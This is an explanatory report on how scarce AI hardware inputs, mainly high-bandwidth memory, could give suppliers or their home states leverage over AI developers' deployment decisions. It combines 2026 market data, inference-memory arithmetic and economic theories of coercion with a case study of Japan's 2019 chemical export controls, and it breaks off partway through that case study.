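# Hardware supply chains as leverage over AI developers' deployment decisions

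## How memory and other scarce parts reach an AI developer

AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, train large AI models and decide how to release them. They run their models on accelerators, chips built for that work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Accelerators need parts that very few firms can make. The scarcest in late 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply practically all of it.

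A supplier, or its home state (the government whose laws bind it), might try to use this narrow dependence on the parts to influence who gets an AI model and on what terms. Whether that could work depends partly on what the part is, how quickly anyone could make more of it, and how many companies handle it before a developer can use it.

### What HBM is and how manufacturers build it

Ordinary computer memory consists of flat chips of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) on a circuit board, some distance from the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks DRAM chips on top of each other and places the stack right next to the processor, with far more wires between the two. In Scientific American's *The AI boom has a memory problem*, the computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh compares this to adding lanes to a highway. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*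 (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a bandwidth of about 2,000 gigabytes per second for one stack of the newest generation, HBM4, and 51 for a standard DDR5 memory module.

*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how stacked memory is made. The maker etches holes through the silicon of a DRAM wafer and fills them with metal. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data between layers. The maker then grinds the wafer thin, adds tiny metal bumps to both faces, and bonds eight, twelve or more memory chips on top of a base die, a logic chip that links the stack to the processor. More than a thousand wires run from a stack to its processor, too many for a circuit board, so both sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Makers build upwards because the stack has to touch the processor's edge, and only two of the four edges are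 free for memory.

Each added layer is another chance for the stack to fail. In Patel and colleagues' simplified arithmetic, if each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-layer stacks survive, but only about 85% of sixteen-layer stacks do. Real yields (the share of output that works) are lower because the vias must also deliver enough power to the top of the stack, and the stack must shed its heat. SK hynix has the most experience with HBM, yet by November 2026 it had raised its HBM4 yield only to the mid-60s per cent, according to a Korean-language report by 조 (2026), *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*. HBM also needs more silicon for the same amount of memory. SK hynix's older DDR4 chips hold 85% more bits per square millimetre than its HBM3, so moving a wafer to HBM reduces the total supply of memory.

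New capacity comes slowly. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates in *AI Has a Memory Problem* that a memory factory costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start operating. Converting an existing DRAM line is faster, but it requires extra tools for the vias, and Patel and colleagues identify those tools as the main bottleneck. The bonding machines must align chips to within a few thousandths of a millimetre or better. The memory must then pass qualification, the testing a customer does before using a supplier's part in its product.

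Qualification can delay even the market leader. The research firm TrendForce reported in June 2026 that SK hynix had problems with the timing of HBM4's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. In the meantime, SK hynix moved some of the idle capacity to ordinary memory. HBM4 also makes suppliers harder to replace, because chip designers now want base dies tailored to their own processors. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes memory makers, which used to sell a commodity, as becoming partners in chip design.

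Some designers have tried to do without HBM. Cerebras and Groq filled their chips with SRAM, a faster memory built into the processor itself, but models grew too large for it and both companies later had to add external DRAM. Ma and Patterson see more promise in high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of chip used in solid-state drives and could hold about ten times as much as HBM. But flash wears out with repeated writing and is slow to begin each read, so it could hold the parts of a model that never change, but a system would still need DRAM for the rest.

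### Market shares and the shortage of 2026

*Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports the latest full set of HBM figures, which come from the research firm Counterpoint and cover the second quarter of 2026. The table also shows TrendForce's third-quarter shares of the whole DRAM market, which are given in full in a Korean-language report, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

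| Maker | Home state | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | Share of all DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | South Korea | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | United States | 18% | 20.6% |

(The HBM column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix as the largest seller of HBM. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026, in Korean) reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein derived these figures from the export statistics of the regions where each company has its plants, so they are much rougher than company accounts. The ranking hardly matters for questions of state power, because both firms are South Korean and together they took more than four-fifths of HBM revenue in the second quarter.

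Samsung's share had been 21% only three months earlier. That jump shows buyers can shift orders among the three makers once a product passes the buyers' tests. Chinese firms such as CXMT are the candidates to become a fourth maker, but in 2025 they were starting with much older generations of HBM.

Demand for memory and other scarce parts has outgrown supply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites Counterpoint figures that put DRAM revenue at nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than four and a half times the level a year earlier. Shipments rose by about 4%, so nearly all of the growth came from higher prices. Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its third-quarter revenue, and that the company told investors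 it had long-term agreements with 14 major customers.

Long-term contracts leave little memory for later buyers. Memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity to such deals, and the big AI and cloud companies are signing for three to five years at a time (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). By August they had settled much of the allocation for 2027. The Korea Daily's *Memory Semiconductor Shortage* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Elon Musk offered Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, a long-term contract. Lee replied that others had proposed the same and asked what else Musk could offer. Musk then offered financial guarantees for a new Samsung plant, and Lee repeated the question. Some buyers have housed staff just outside Samsung's factories to monitor deliveries.

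Prices are still rising, but more slowly, partly because long-term contracts now cap the price of about half of all purchases. TrendForce expects contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter. It also expects shipments to grow that quarter, but unnamed industry sources quoted in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters. They may have meant the memory left for buyers without contracts, because a fall that large in total output would be hard to reconcile with the capacity makers are adding. There is less dispute about how long the shortages will last. CSIS cites industry forecasts of shortages through at least 2027, and Samsung has warned that they could last until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*).

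### The other narrow steps

Memory is one of several steps that a handful of firms control. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174. The cloud market scores 1,410 and the use of leading AI models about 1,150, so AI developers face far more competition than the companies they depend on.

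**Fabrication and packaging.** Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors for most leading accelerators and joins them to memory in a process called CoWoS. A single firm does close to 90% of this packaging, giving the step a score of 8,100. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded, and memory became the bottleneck. Processors were easier to get. The four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid phone and PC companies for more.

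**Lithography.** ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, so its market has the maximum concentration score of 10,000. These machines are used to make memory as well as processors. Epoch AI cites reports that big customers have offered to pay for the ones the memory maker SK hynix needs, and for whole new production lines.

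**Chip design.** Nvidia controls the design of its accelerators and the software that runs on them. It owns no large factory in this chain and buys the rest, including memory, from other companies, which makes it the memory makers' most important customer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. AMD, Google and Amazon took most of what was left.

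Higher memory prices have reduced Nvidia's profit margin without stopping its sales. The company expects to keep 71–72% of its fourth-quarter revenue after production costs, a smaller share than before, according to a Korean-language report by 이 (2026), *[글로벌 이슈K] "엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*. Akimitsu argues that an upstream part is usually such a small share of the final product's cost that a higher price does little damage, and that the real threat is losing the part altogether. This applies even to HBM, which made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025, because with margins like Nvidia's, all production costs together come to less than 30% of the selling price. Nvidia can therefore absorb a large increase in memory prices, whereas losing its memory supply would stop it from shipping accelerators.

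### From the memory maker to the AI developer

In the usual pattern, SK hynix finishes a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at a plant in South Korea and sells it to a chip designer, such as Nvidia, that has already qualified the part. The stack goes to TSMC, which mounts it beside one of the designer's processors. A contract manufacturer such as Hon Hai or Wistron builds the packaged accelerator into a server, and a cloud company buys the server and installs it in a data centre. The AI developer then pays the cloud company for hours of computing. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places cloud companies between the makers of hardware and the developers of models.

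Supply is direct when the developer itself buys the part, and indirect when the part arrives inside a chip designer's or cloud company's product. Most HBM reaches developers indirectly. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a major consumer. Google and Amazon fit both categories because each designs accelerators, rents out computing and trains its own models. Amazon buys its HBM straight from the memory makers, while other companies leave that to the firms that help design their chips. This supply is direct for Amazon's own models but indirect for outside developers who rent the same accelerators.

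OpenAI is the large exception among the independent developers. In 2025 it reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data-centre project, which CSIS equates to about 40% of world output. That figure is a maximum, and the amount of memory actually delivered could be much less. The three-to-five-year contracts of 2026 suggest that more AI companies are now dealing directly with memory makers, but it is hard to know how many. Cen and colleagues, who mapped the industry using some 13,000 public documents, point out that such documents omit private deals.

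Indirect supply also limits what a memory maker can do to any one developer. SK hynix sells to Nvidia, and Nvidia's accelerators go to many cloud companies, each with many tenants. To cut off a single developer, SK hynix would need help from a company further down the chain, or it would have to hurt many other customers too.

### What a memory shortage does to deployment

A deployment decision is a developer's choice of who may use a model, when, where and for what purposes, at what price and volume, and with which safeguards. Memory most directly affects volume. To answer users, an accelerator must keep the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It must also store intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) in every ongoing conversation. These results, called the key-value cache, take up more memory as a conversation gets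 longer. To produce each new token, the accelerator reads the weights and the cache again, and it often spends more time waiting for this data than calculating.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not describe any company's actual service. Take a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (the units that store the intermediate results) of dimension 128, and let every stored value occupy 2 bytes. Each token needs both a key and a value, hence the first 2 in the sum:

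2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

A conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, then takes up about 33 GB. A server with eight accelerators of 288 GB each, the capacity of Nvidia's B300, has 2,304 GB of memory. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take 140 GB at 2 bytes each, which leaves 2,164 GB, enough for 66 such conversations at once. With 30% less memory, the server would have about 1,613 GB. The weights would still take 140 GB, leaving 1,473 GB, enough for 44 conversations.

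So a 30% cut in memory removes a third of the capacity, and the loss grows with the size of the model. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 746 GB, so its weights alone would need three B300s. With that model on the same eight-accelerator server, 30% less memory would remove 44% of the space for conversations. In a smaller example from *FlashAccel* (2026), Qwen3-32B fills about 64 GB of an Nvidia H100's 80 GB and each 8,000-token request needs about 2 GB, so the chip can serve at most eight requests at once.

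In practice, a shortage would probably limit capacity less than this example suggests, for two reasons. First, a shortage usually reduces the number of servers rather than the memory in each, so capacity would fall roughly in line with supply, by 30% rather than a third. Second, developers can use memory more efficiently. If the model in the example stored its cache at 1 byte per value, each conversation would take half the space, and even the reduced server would hold 89 conversations, more than the full server did before. This may reduce accuracy somewhat. Patel and colleagues observe that engineers drop such techniques whenever a new chip brings more memory, then have to rediscover them when models have grown to fill it.

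A developer that has run out of such savings must ration. It can raise prices, cap the length of conversations, limit how much each customer may use, put off a release or keep a model for its best-paying clients. A shortage can force any of these deployment decisions, but it gives a developer no particular reason to forbid a use, give a foreign government's agencies access or change a safeguard unless someone attaches such a condition to the supply.

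A shortage that limits everyone is therefore not yet leverage, if leverage means the ability to change another party's decision because refusing would hurt it more than complying. A dispute in the HBM industry shows what a threat aimed at one company looks like. Until the autumn of 2024, SK hynix bought all its HBM bonding machines from Hanmi, a South Korean toolmaker. Then it placed a large order with a rival, Hanwha, allegedly at a higher price. In April 2025, Hanmi pulled its service engineers out of SK hynix's factories. Hanwha's machines had not arrived, and those SK hynix had ordered from another firm, ASMPT, did not work for its twelve-layer stacks. According to Patel and colleagues, SK hynix was at most months away from being unable to ship its most important products. It placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back. Patel and colleagues doubted that Hanmi could gain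 much more from its position, because its competitors were already hurrying to improve their own machines.

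## When dependence on a supplier becomes leverage

Hanmi got its order because, for a few months, SK hynix needed Hanmi's engineers more than Hanmi needed SK hynix's goodwill. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied when such dependence lets one side change the other's decisions. They broadly agree that the answer depends on what each side would lose if the relationship ended. Measuring that loss, or establishing who has the legal means to cause it, is harder.

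### Power as the other side's dependence

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) traces modern research on the subject to the economist Albert Hirschman. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Hirschman tried to explain how Germany had put economic pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. He argued that both countries gain from trade, but one can usually manage without it more easily. The country that would suffer more from losing the trade has a reason to keep its partner content, even if the partner never makes a threat. Hirschman called this the influence effect. It grows with the gain a country draws from the trade and with the time it would need to find other partners.

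Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which a country can use trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases towards partners it trusts, leaving outsiders with less leverage over it. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the same behaviour today in the stockpiling of rare earths and the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

The concentration index that Akimitsu applies to memory also comes from Hirschman's book. Hirschman devised it to measure how far a country relied on a few trading partners, and economists later adopted it to measure competition between firms. A high score is a warning sign for a buyer, but it doesn't measure what a particular buyer would lose in a cutoff.

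The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if B badly wants something A controls, and less if B can get it elsewhere. A supplier also depends on its customers, so its advantage is the difference between the two dependences. SK hynix needs Nvidia's orders just as Nvidia needs SK hynix's memory, but in the shortage of 2026 a memory maker that lost a customer could find another quickly, while the customer would struggle to find more memory. Clayton and colleagues argue that a buyer's threat to stop buying likewise hurts only if other buyers are scarce. Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas did less damage than intended because China and India kept buying.

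Emerson also listed the ways a weaker party can restore the balance, and each has a counterpart in the AI industry. The weaker party can reduce its need for what the stronger party supplies, as a developer does when it makes its models use less memory. It can find other sources, for example by qualifying another memory maker. It can join with other buyers so that the supplier has nowhere else to sell. Or it can give the stronger party something it comes to need, such as access to an AI model.

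### Chokepoints, panopticons and the law behind them

Hirschman and Emerson mostly wrote about dependence between two parties, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) covers whole networks. Companies seeking efficiency tend to route their business through a few central firms, or hubs, often because a service is more useful when everyone else uses it too. A state with authority over a hub can use it against other countries, which Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence.

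A state can do so in two ways. Through the chokepoint effect, it cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it. Through the panopticon effect, it reads the information that passes through. (The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.)

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks.

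A state can use a hub as leverage only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to give it orders. In finance, the United States had both. On the internet, it used the panopticon effect by making American companies hand over data, but not the chokepoint effect, because it had no comparable institution for making them shut out foreign users. The European Union had SWIFT's headquarters on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. It exercised control over SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, and then under American prodding.

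The same test is hard to meet for memory. South Korea has jurisdiction over the two largest makers of HBM. To use them as a chokepoint against one AI developer, it would also need legal power to block or condition exports according to the final user, and a way to know who that user is. When an HBM stack leaves South Korea, the accelerator it will go into may not yet have a buyer. The memory maker sees the chip designer's orders, while the cloud company sees how much computing the developer uses. Since most of the large chip designers and cloud companies are American, the United States probably has better information about any one developer than South Korea does, and more places to intervene.

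HBM doesn't fit the theory perfectly either. Farrell and Newman exclude markets such as oil, which have too many sellers for any state to control a central point. HBM has only three sellers, but that is because the product is expensive and difficult to make, not because buyers gain much from using the same seller as others. A fourth memory maker could win customers one by one if it learned to make the part, whereas a rival to SWIFT would have to persuade thousands of banks to move at roughly the same time.

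### How much a threat can obtain

Farrell and Newman explain who can make a threat. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have built a series of economic models of what it can achieve. They define power as the ability to make a foreign company or government do something costly that it would not otherwise do. The target compares two outcomes. If it complies, it keeps its supply and bears the cost of the concession. If it refuses, it avoids that cost and takes the punishment. It therefore complies only when

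cost of the concession ≤ value with the supply − value without it

Economists call this the participation constraint. The right-hand side is the most anyone can demand, because the target would rather lose the supply than concede more. The concession can be something other than money. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) includes trade restrictions and political concessions, and a change in who may use an AI model would also fit.

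For a threat to stop selling, the 2025 paper gives a formula for the target's loss:

loss = β × 1/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending on the threatened inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the target can replace one input with another, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to inputs. The result is a fall in the logarithm of output, which can be converted into a percentage. The table gives illustrative results for β = 0.9.

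| Share of inputs cut off | Fall in output if substitution is fairly easy (σ = 3) | Fall in output if substitution is hard (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 60% |
| 50% | 27% | 71% |
| 85% | 57% | 97% |
| 95% | 74% | over 99% |

When substitution is easy, going from 40% to 50% control adds about 6 percentage points to the loss, while going from 85% to 95% adds about 17. Clayton and colleagues emphasise this nonlinearity. The last few per cent of supply matter more because they let the target buy elsewhere. If the inputs are memory from different makers, South Korea's two makers, with 83% of HBM revenue, are close to the 85% row, while SK hynix alone, with 50%, has far less power.

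The formula holds only when σ is above 1. At or below 1, losing any one input stops production. Both cases occur in an accelerator. One maker's HBM can replace another's once the customer has tested it, but a processor designed for HBM cannot run without HBM. A buyer that loses one supplier therefore depends almost entirely on the other makers, which have little to spare in a shortage.

A state gains further power by combining threats. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) starts from the fact that contracts across borders are hard to enforce. A buyer might take delivery and not pay in full. One supplier can punish this by refusing future orders, but the buyer may decide it can do without that supplier. If a dominant state gets all the suppliers under its influence to refuse together, a buyer that cheats one of them loses access to them all. Suppliers can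 then safely sell more, which also benefits the buyer, and the state can ask for part of the buyer's benefit as a concession.

In this version, a target that declines the state's offer keeps the trade it had before and loses only the extra benefit. An extension of the model adds the threat to cut off any target that refuses. Either way, the state is most powerful when it combines every threat it can. These threats can involve different kinds of relationships, and Clayton and colleagues mention access to the dollar system alongside semiconductors. A business group such as SK Group, which is a supplier, an investor and a customer of Anthropic, might combine relationships on a smaller scale.

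### A developer that loses half its memory supply

An invented example makes the ceiling concrete. A developer gets half of its memory from one maker, and the maker cuts it off. Within a year, rival makers replace a third of the missing memory. The developer is still short of two-thirds of a half, which is a third of its capacity. If $60 billion of annual revenue scales with capacity, then $20 billion is at stake:

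1/2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3

1/3 × $60 billion = $20 billion

The answer is very sensitive to how much the rivals can replace.

| Share of the gap that rivals fill | Capacity lost | Revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $30 billion |
| One third | 33% | $20 billion |
| Two thirds | 17% | $10 billion |
| All | 0% | $0 |

On these numbers, a demand that would cost the developer $1 billion should succeed, and a demand to leave a market worth $30 billion should fail. Many deployment decisions concern one customer, one country or a few months' delay, and cost much less than $20 billion, so they would be easy to influence if the developer had only lost business to consider. It must also consider how its own government would respond. If the home state forbids the concession, or would punish the developer for it, even a commercially trivial demand could cost more than the memory is worth.

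The $20 billion is also a rough upper figure for the first year, because it assumes the developer's whole capacity depends on this year's deliveries, whereas accelerators already in a data centre keep working. If the year's deliveries were meant to double the developer's capacity, losing a third of them would leave capacity a sixth below plan and put $10 billion of revenue at stake. The lost profit would be smaller, since the developer does not pay for computing it never receives. If that saves it half of the lost revenue, the damage falls to $5 billion. However, customers who cannot get service may leave for a competitor and stay there, which would add to the loss.

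**Two makers acting together.** Suppose the first maker's home state also controls a second maker, which supplies 30% of the developer's memory. If only the second maker stopped selling and rivals replaced a third of the gap, the developer would lose 20% of its capacity, or $12 billion. The two threats made separately would be worth $20 billion and $12 billion. If both makers stopped at once, neither could fill in for the other, and the one remaining maker might replace only a tenth of the 80% gap. The developer would then lose 72% of its capacity, or about $43 billion, which is $11 billion more than the two separate threats combined. A South Korean government able to direct both SK hynix and Samsung would therefore have far more leverage than either company acting alone.

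**Why a shortage makes the threat easier to believe.** As Clayton and colleagues note, a seller that carries out a threat to stop selling has to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price, and a target that knows this may doubt the threat. Say the maker sells the developer $6 billion of memory a year. In a weak market, it might have to cut the price by 20% to sell that memory elsewhere, which would cost it $1.2 billion a year. In a shortage, another buyer takes the memory at once and at full price, so carrying out the threat costs the maker almost nothing. Rival makers also have less memory to spare, which moves the developer up the table towards $30 billion.

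Long-term contracts reduce this effect. A maker that broke one would owe damages and alarm its other customers with contracts. The threat is most believable for memory that the maker has not yet promised to anyone, such as extra deliveries or next year's allocation. A state may also accept a loss that a company would not. Carrying out an expensive threat once can make later threats against other targets more convincing.

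A memory maker has less leverage over a developer it supplies indirectly, because it can't choose which developer to hurt. Suppose its memory reaches the developer inside a chip designer's accelerators, and the developer receives a tenth of those accelerators. If the maker withholds the same amount of memory as before, and the designer cuts every customer's shipments by the same proportion, the developer loses $2 billion rather than the $20 billion it would lose if the maker could target it alone. The designer's other customers, with whom the maker has no dispute, bear the other nine-tenths of the shortage. To inflict the full $20 billion loss on the developer, the maker would have to withhold ten times as much memory from the designer, one of its best customers.

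In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton and colleagues restrict joint threats to companies at most one step away from the dominant state's own companies, because it would be unrealistic for a state to threaten a firm with which it has no immediate relationship. A supplier that has no such relationship with its target can try putting pressure on a company between them. The United States did this when it told European banks to stop financing trade with Iran, and the banks obeyed because their American business was worth more to them. Between memory suppliers and AI developers, the company in the middle is typically Nvidia. A threat strong enough to make Nvidia drop an American AI developer would put a great deal of the supplier's own business at risk.

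### Threats, bargains and shortages

The same comparison of outcomes also distinguishes threats, bargains and plain shortages. They differ in how much revenue the developer earns if it agrees to a request and if it refuses. The figures below again start from $60 billion.

| Situation | Revenue if the developer agrees | Revenue if it refuses | Most the supplier could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, with no condition | $40 billion | $40 billion | Nothing |
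| Threat to withhold existing supply | $60 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Offer of extra supply | $80 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |

In the shortage, no decision the developer makes about its models will get it more memory. The supplier can ask for as much with the offer as with the threat. But if the developer gives in to the threat, it ends up worse off than before by whatever it conceded, whereas accepting the offer leaves it better off unless the supplier takes the whole gain.

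*Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's argument that a dominant state can make everyone better off while steering the outcome as close as possible to the one it prefers. An agreement can therefore benefit both sides and still reflect unequal power.

It may be unclear what the developer would have received anyway. If it expected more memory next year and a supplier makes the increase conditional on a favour, the supplier can call this an offer even if the developer experiences it as a threat. The same ambiguity arose when Samsung's chairman asked Elon Musk what else Musk could offer for a long-term contract. Musk had no right to the memory, but he also had no easy alternative during a shortage. The most useful evidence in such cases is a contract, an earlier delivery schedule or the treatment of comparable customers, because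 any of these can show what would have happened without the request.

### Overuse, substitution and retaliation

The political scientist Daniel Drezner warned in 2015 that the United States could lose its financial power by using it too freely. Farrell and Newman report his argument that this would most likely happen if American allies decided the United States was abusing its position and left the network. Allies matter most because they control other hubs or could build alternatives. Rivals also react, and the Chinese government seems to have begun broadly reassessing its reliance on foreign chips when the United States barred the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from its suppliers in 2018.

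Farrell and Newman accept much of this but reply that leaving a network is expensive, so states stay until remaining does them more harm than good. Clayton and colleagues add that a dominant state can protect its power by committing to limit how it uses that power, for instance through an international organisation. In their basic model of financial services, a dominant state that cannot make such a commitment drives every other country to build its own system and stop using the shared one. All of them end up worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defences against it. A memory-producing state has a similar reason for restraint, especially if its customers are based in an allied state.

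A supplier can lose leverage even before it carries out a threat, because developers and governments that expect one will start looking for alternatives. Suppose the developer in the example sees a 5% chance each year of a cutoff that would cost it $20 billion. Its expected loss is $1 billion a year, so it could sensibly spend up to that much each year on a second source that removed the risk. Because power is nonlinear, even a modest second source may be enough to take away much of a near-monopolist's leverage. Clayton and colleagues find that firms produce more at home when they expect threats to withhold goods, and that expecting rewards has a weaker effect because refusing a reward leaves a firm no worse off. On this reasoning, leverage through offers should last longer than leverage through threats.

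How much that helps a developer depends on timing. New factories and qualification take a long time, but a decision about who receives a new AI model may be made within weeks. A supplier can therefore win a dispute and still lose market share later, as may yet happen to Hanmi. Japan's controls in 2019 and China's in 2025 give some measure of how quickly buyers adapt.

An older objection is that dependence is usually mutual. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman set out to challenge, expected networks to have several hubs and the inequalities between them to shrink. Nye later argued that states with entangled economies are less likely to attack each other because they would also hurt themselves. Farrell and Newman answer that finance and the internet became more centralised over time. The memory industry provides evidence for both views. It is highly concentrated, but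 its South Korean leaders need Dutch lithography machines and American customers, so South Korea would have to expect retaliation if it cut off an American developer. In the main version of Clayton and colleagues' model, only one state can make threats, so the model probably overstates what South Korea could demand from a company under American protection.

The evidence for all these theories is weaker than their reasoning. The formal model assumes that everyone knows exactly how much damage a cutoff would do, so a rational state demands only what the target will accept, and the target complies. In reality, both sides can misjudge. Failed threats can also be easier to observe because they can end in a very visible cutoff, while threats that succeed in private may leave no public record. Clayton and colleagues themselves say that the field still needs credible evidence of the effects of threats.

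### Five questions for each case

When a developer changes a decision shortly after a memory maker complains, the cause may be leverage, coincidence, a shortage or an ordinary deal. Five questions help to distinguish them.

1. **Who controls what?** This means identifying the part, the companies that can supply it, the state that can give them orders and the law it would use. It also means checking whether the developer buys the part directly, and how much of it other suppliers could replace in the time available.

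2. **What did anyone withhold or threaten to withhold?** A delivery that stopped, a licence that a government refused or a written condition is strong evidence. The mere fact that a supplier could have stopped selling is much weaker, although a developer may act on that possibility without hearing a threat.

3. **What did the supplier or state ask for?** A request for a higher price or a larger order is ordinary commerce. Leverage over deployment requires a request that would change a deployment decision.

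4. **What did the developer do?** The relevant comparison is with what it had already planned. Full compliance, a partial concession and a refusal each say something about how the developer valued the supply, and a developer that refuses and then loses nothing suggests that the threat was empty.

5. **What else could explain it?** The developer may have wanted the customer's business, obeyed its own government, run short of computing capacity or changed its mind about a safety risk. If one of these would have produced the same decision at the same time, the case is poor evidence of leverage, however dependent the developer was.

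## Two state controls on chip inputs: Japan in 2019 and China in 2025

During disputes with other governments, Japan and China have each restricted materials that chipmakers need. In July 2019, amid a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each contract to export any of three chemicals to South Korea. In October 2025, during a trade dispute, China announced rare-earth controls that would also have covered some goods made abroad. Neither state was trying to change how an AI developer releases its models, but both cases show what a state can gain by restricting supplies to chipmakers.

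### Japan's licences for three chemicals

On 4 July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints a circuit pattern; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes mainly into flexible displays. Until then, Japanese exporters could send all three under bulk licences, each covering many shipments. Under the new rules, they had to report the end user and the product's specifications for every contract, and officials could refuse permission (Makioka and Zhang, *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, 2024). In August, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of preferred trading partners.

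Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) justified the controls in its Japanese-language announcement, *大韓民国向け輸出管理の運用の見直しについて* (2019), by saying that trust between the two countries had broken down and that there had been "inappropriate" cases involving exports to South Korea. It did not say what the cases were. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control institute, defended the measures in *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) and suggested what the cases might have been. For example, South Korean firms had sent some Japanese hydrogen fluoride on to their factories in China, and South Korea had recorded 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods since 2015.

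The South Korean government saw the licences as retaliation. In 2018, its Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan insisted that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. Japan may have had real security concerns too, but METI's complaint about broken trust strongly suggests that the court ruling played a part. South Korea removed Japan from its own preferred list and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

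### What happened to each material

*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) compared South Korea's imports from Japan in the 18 months before and after the announcement. In the table, 100 is the average monthly value before the announcement.

| Material | Imports from Japan, July 2019 | Monthly average, July 2019–Dec 2020 | Japan's share of imports before | Japan's share after |
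|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17 | 12 | 42.8% | 10.9% |
| Photoresist | 192 | 110 | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 109 | 83 | 44.6% | 39.9% |

(The photoresist shares leave out imports from Belgium, for reasons explained below.)

**Hydrogen fluoride.** To test whether something other than the controls could explain the collapse, Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea with its exports to other countries and its exports of related products. They estimate that the controls cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. An earlier version of their paper (2023) put the fall at 87.9%, so the exact figure depends on the method.

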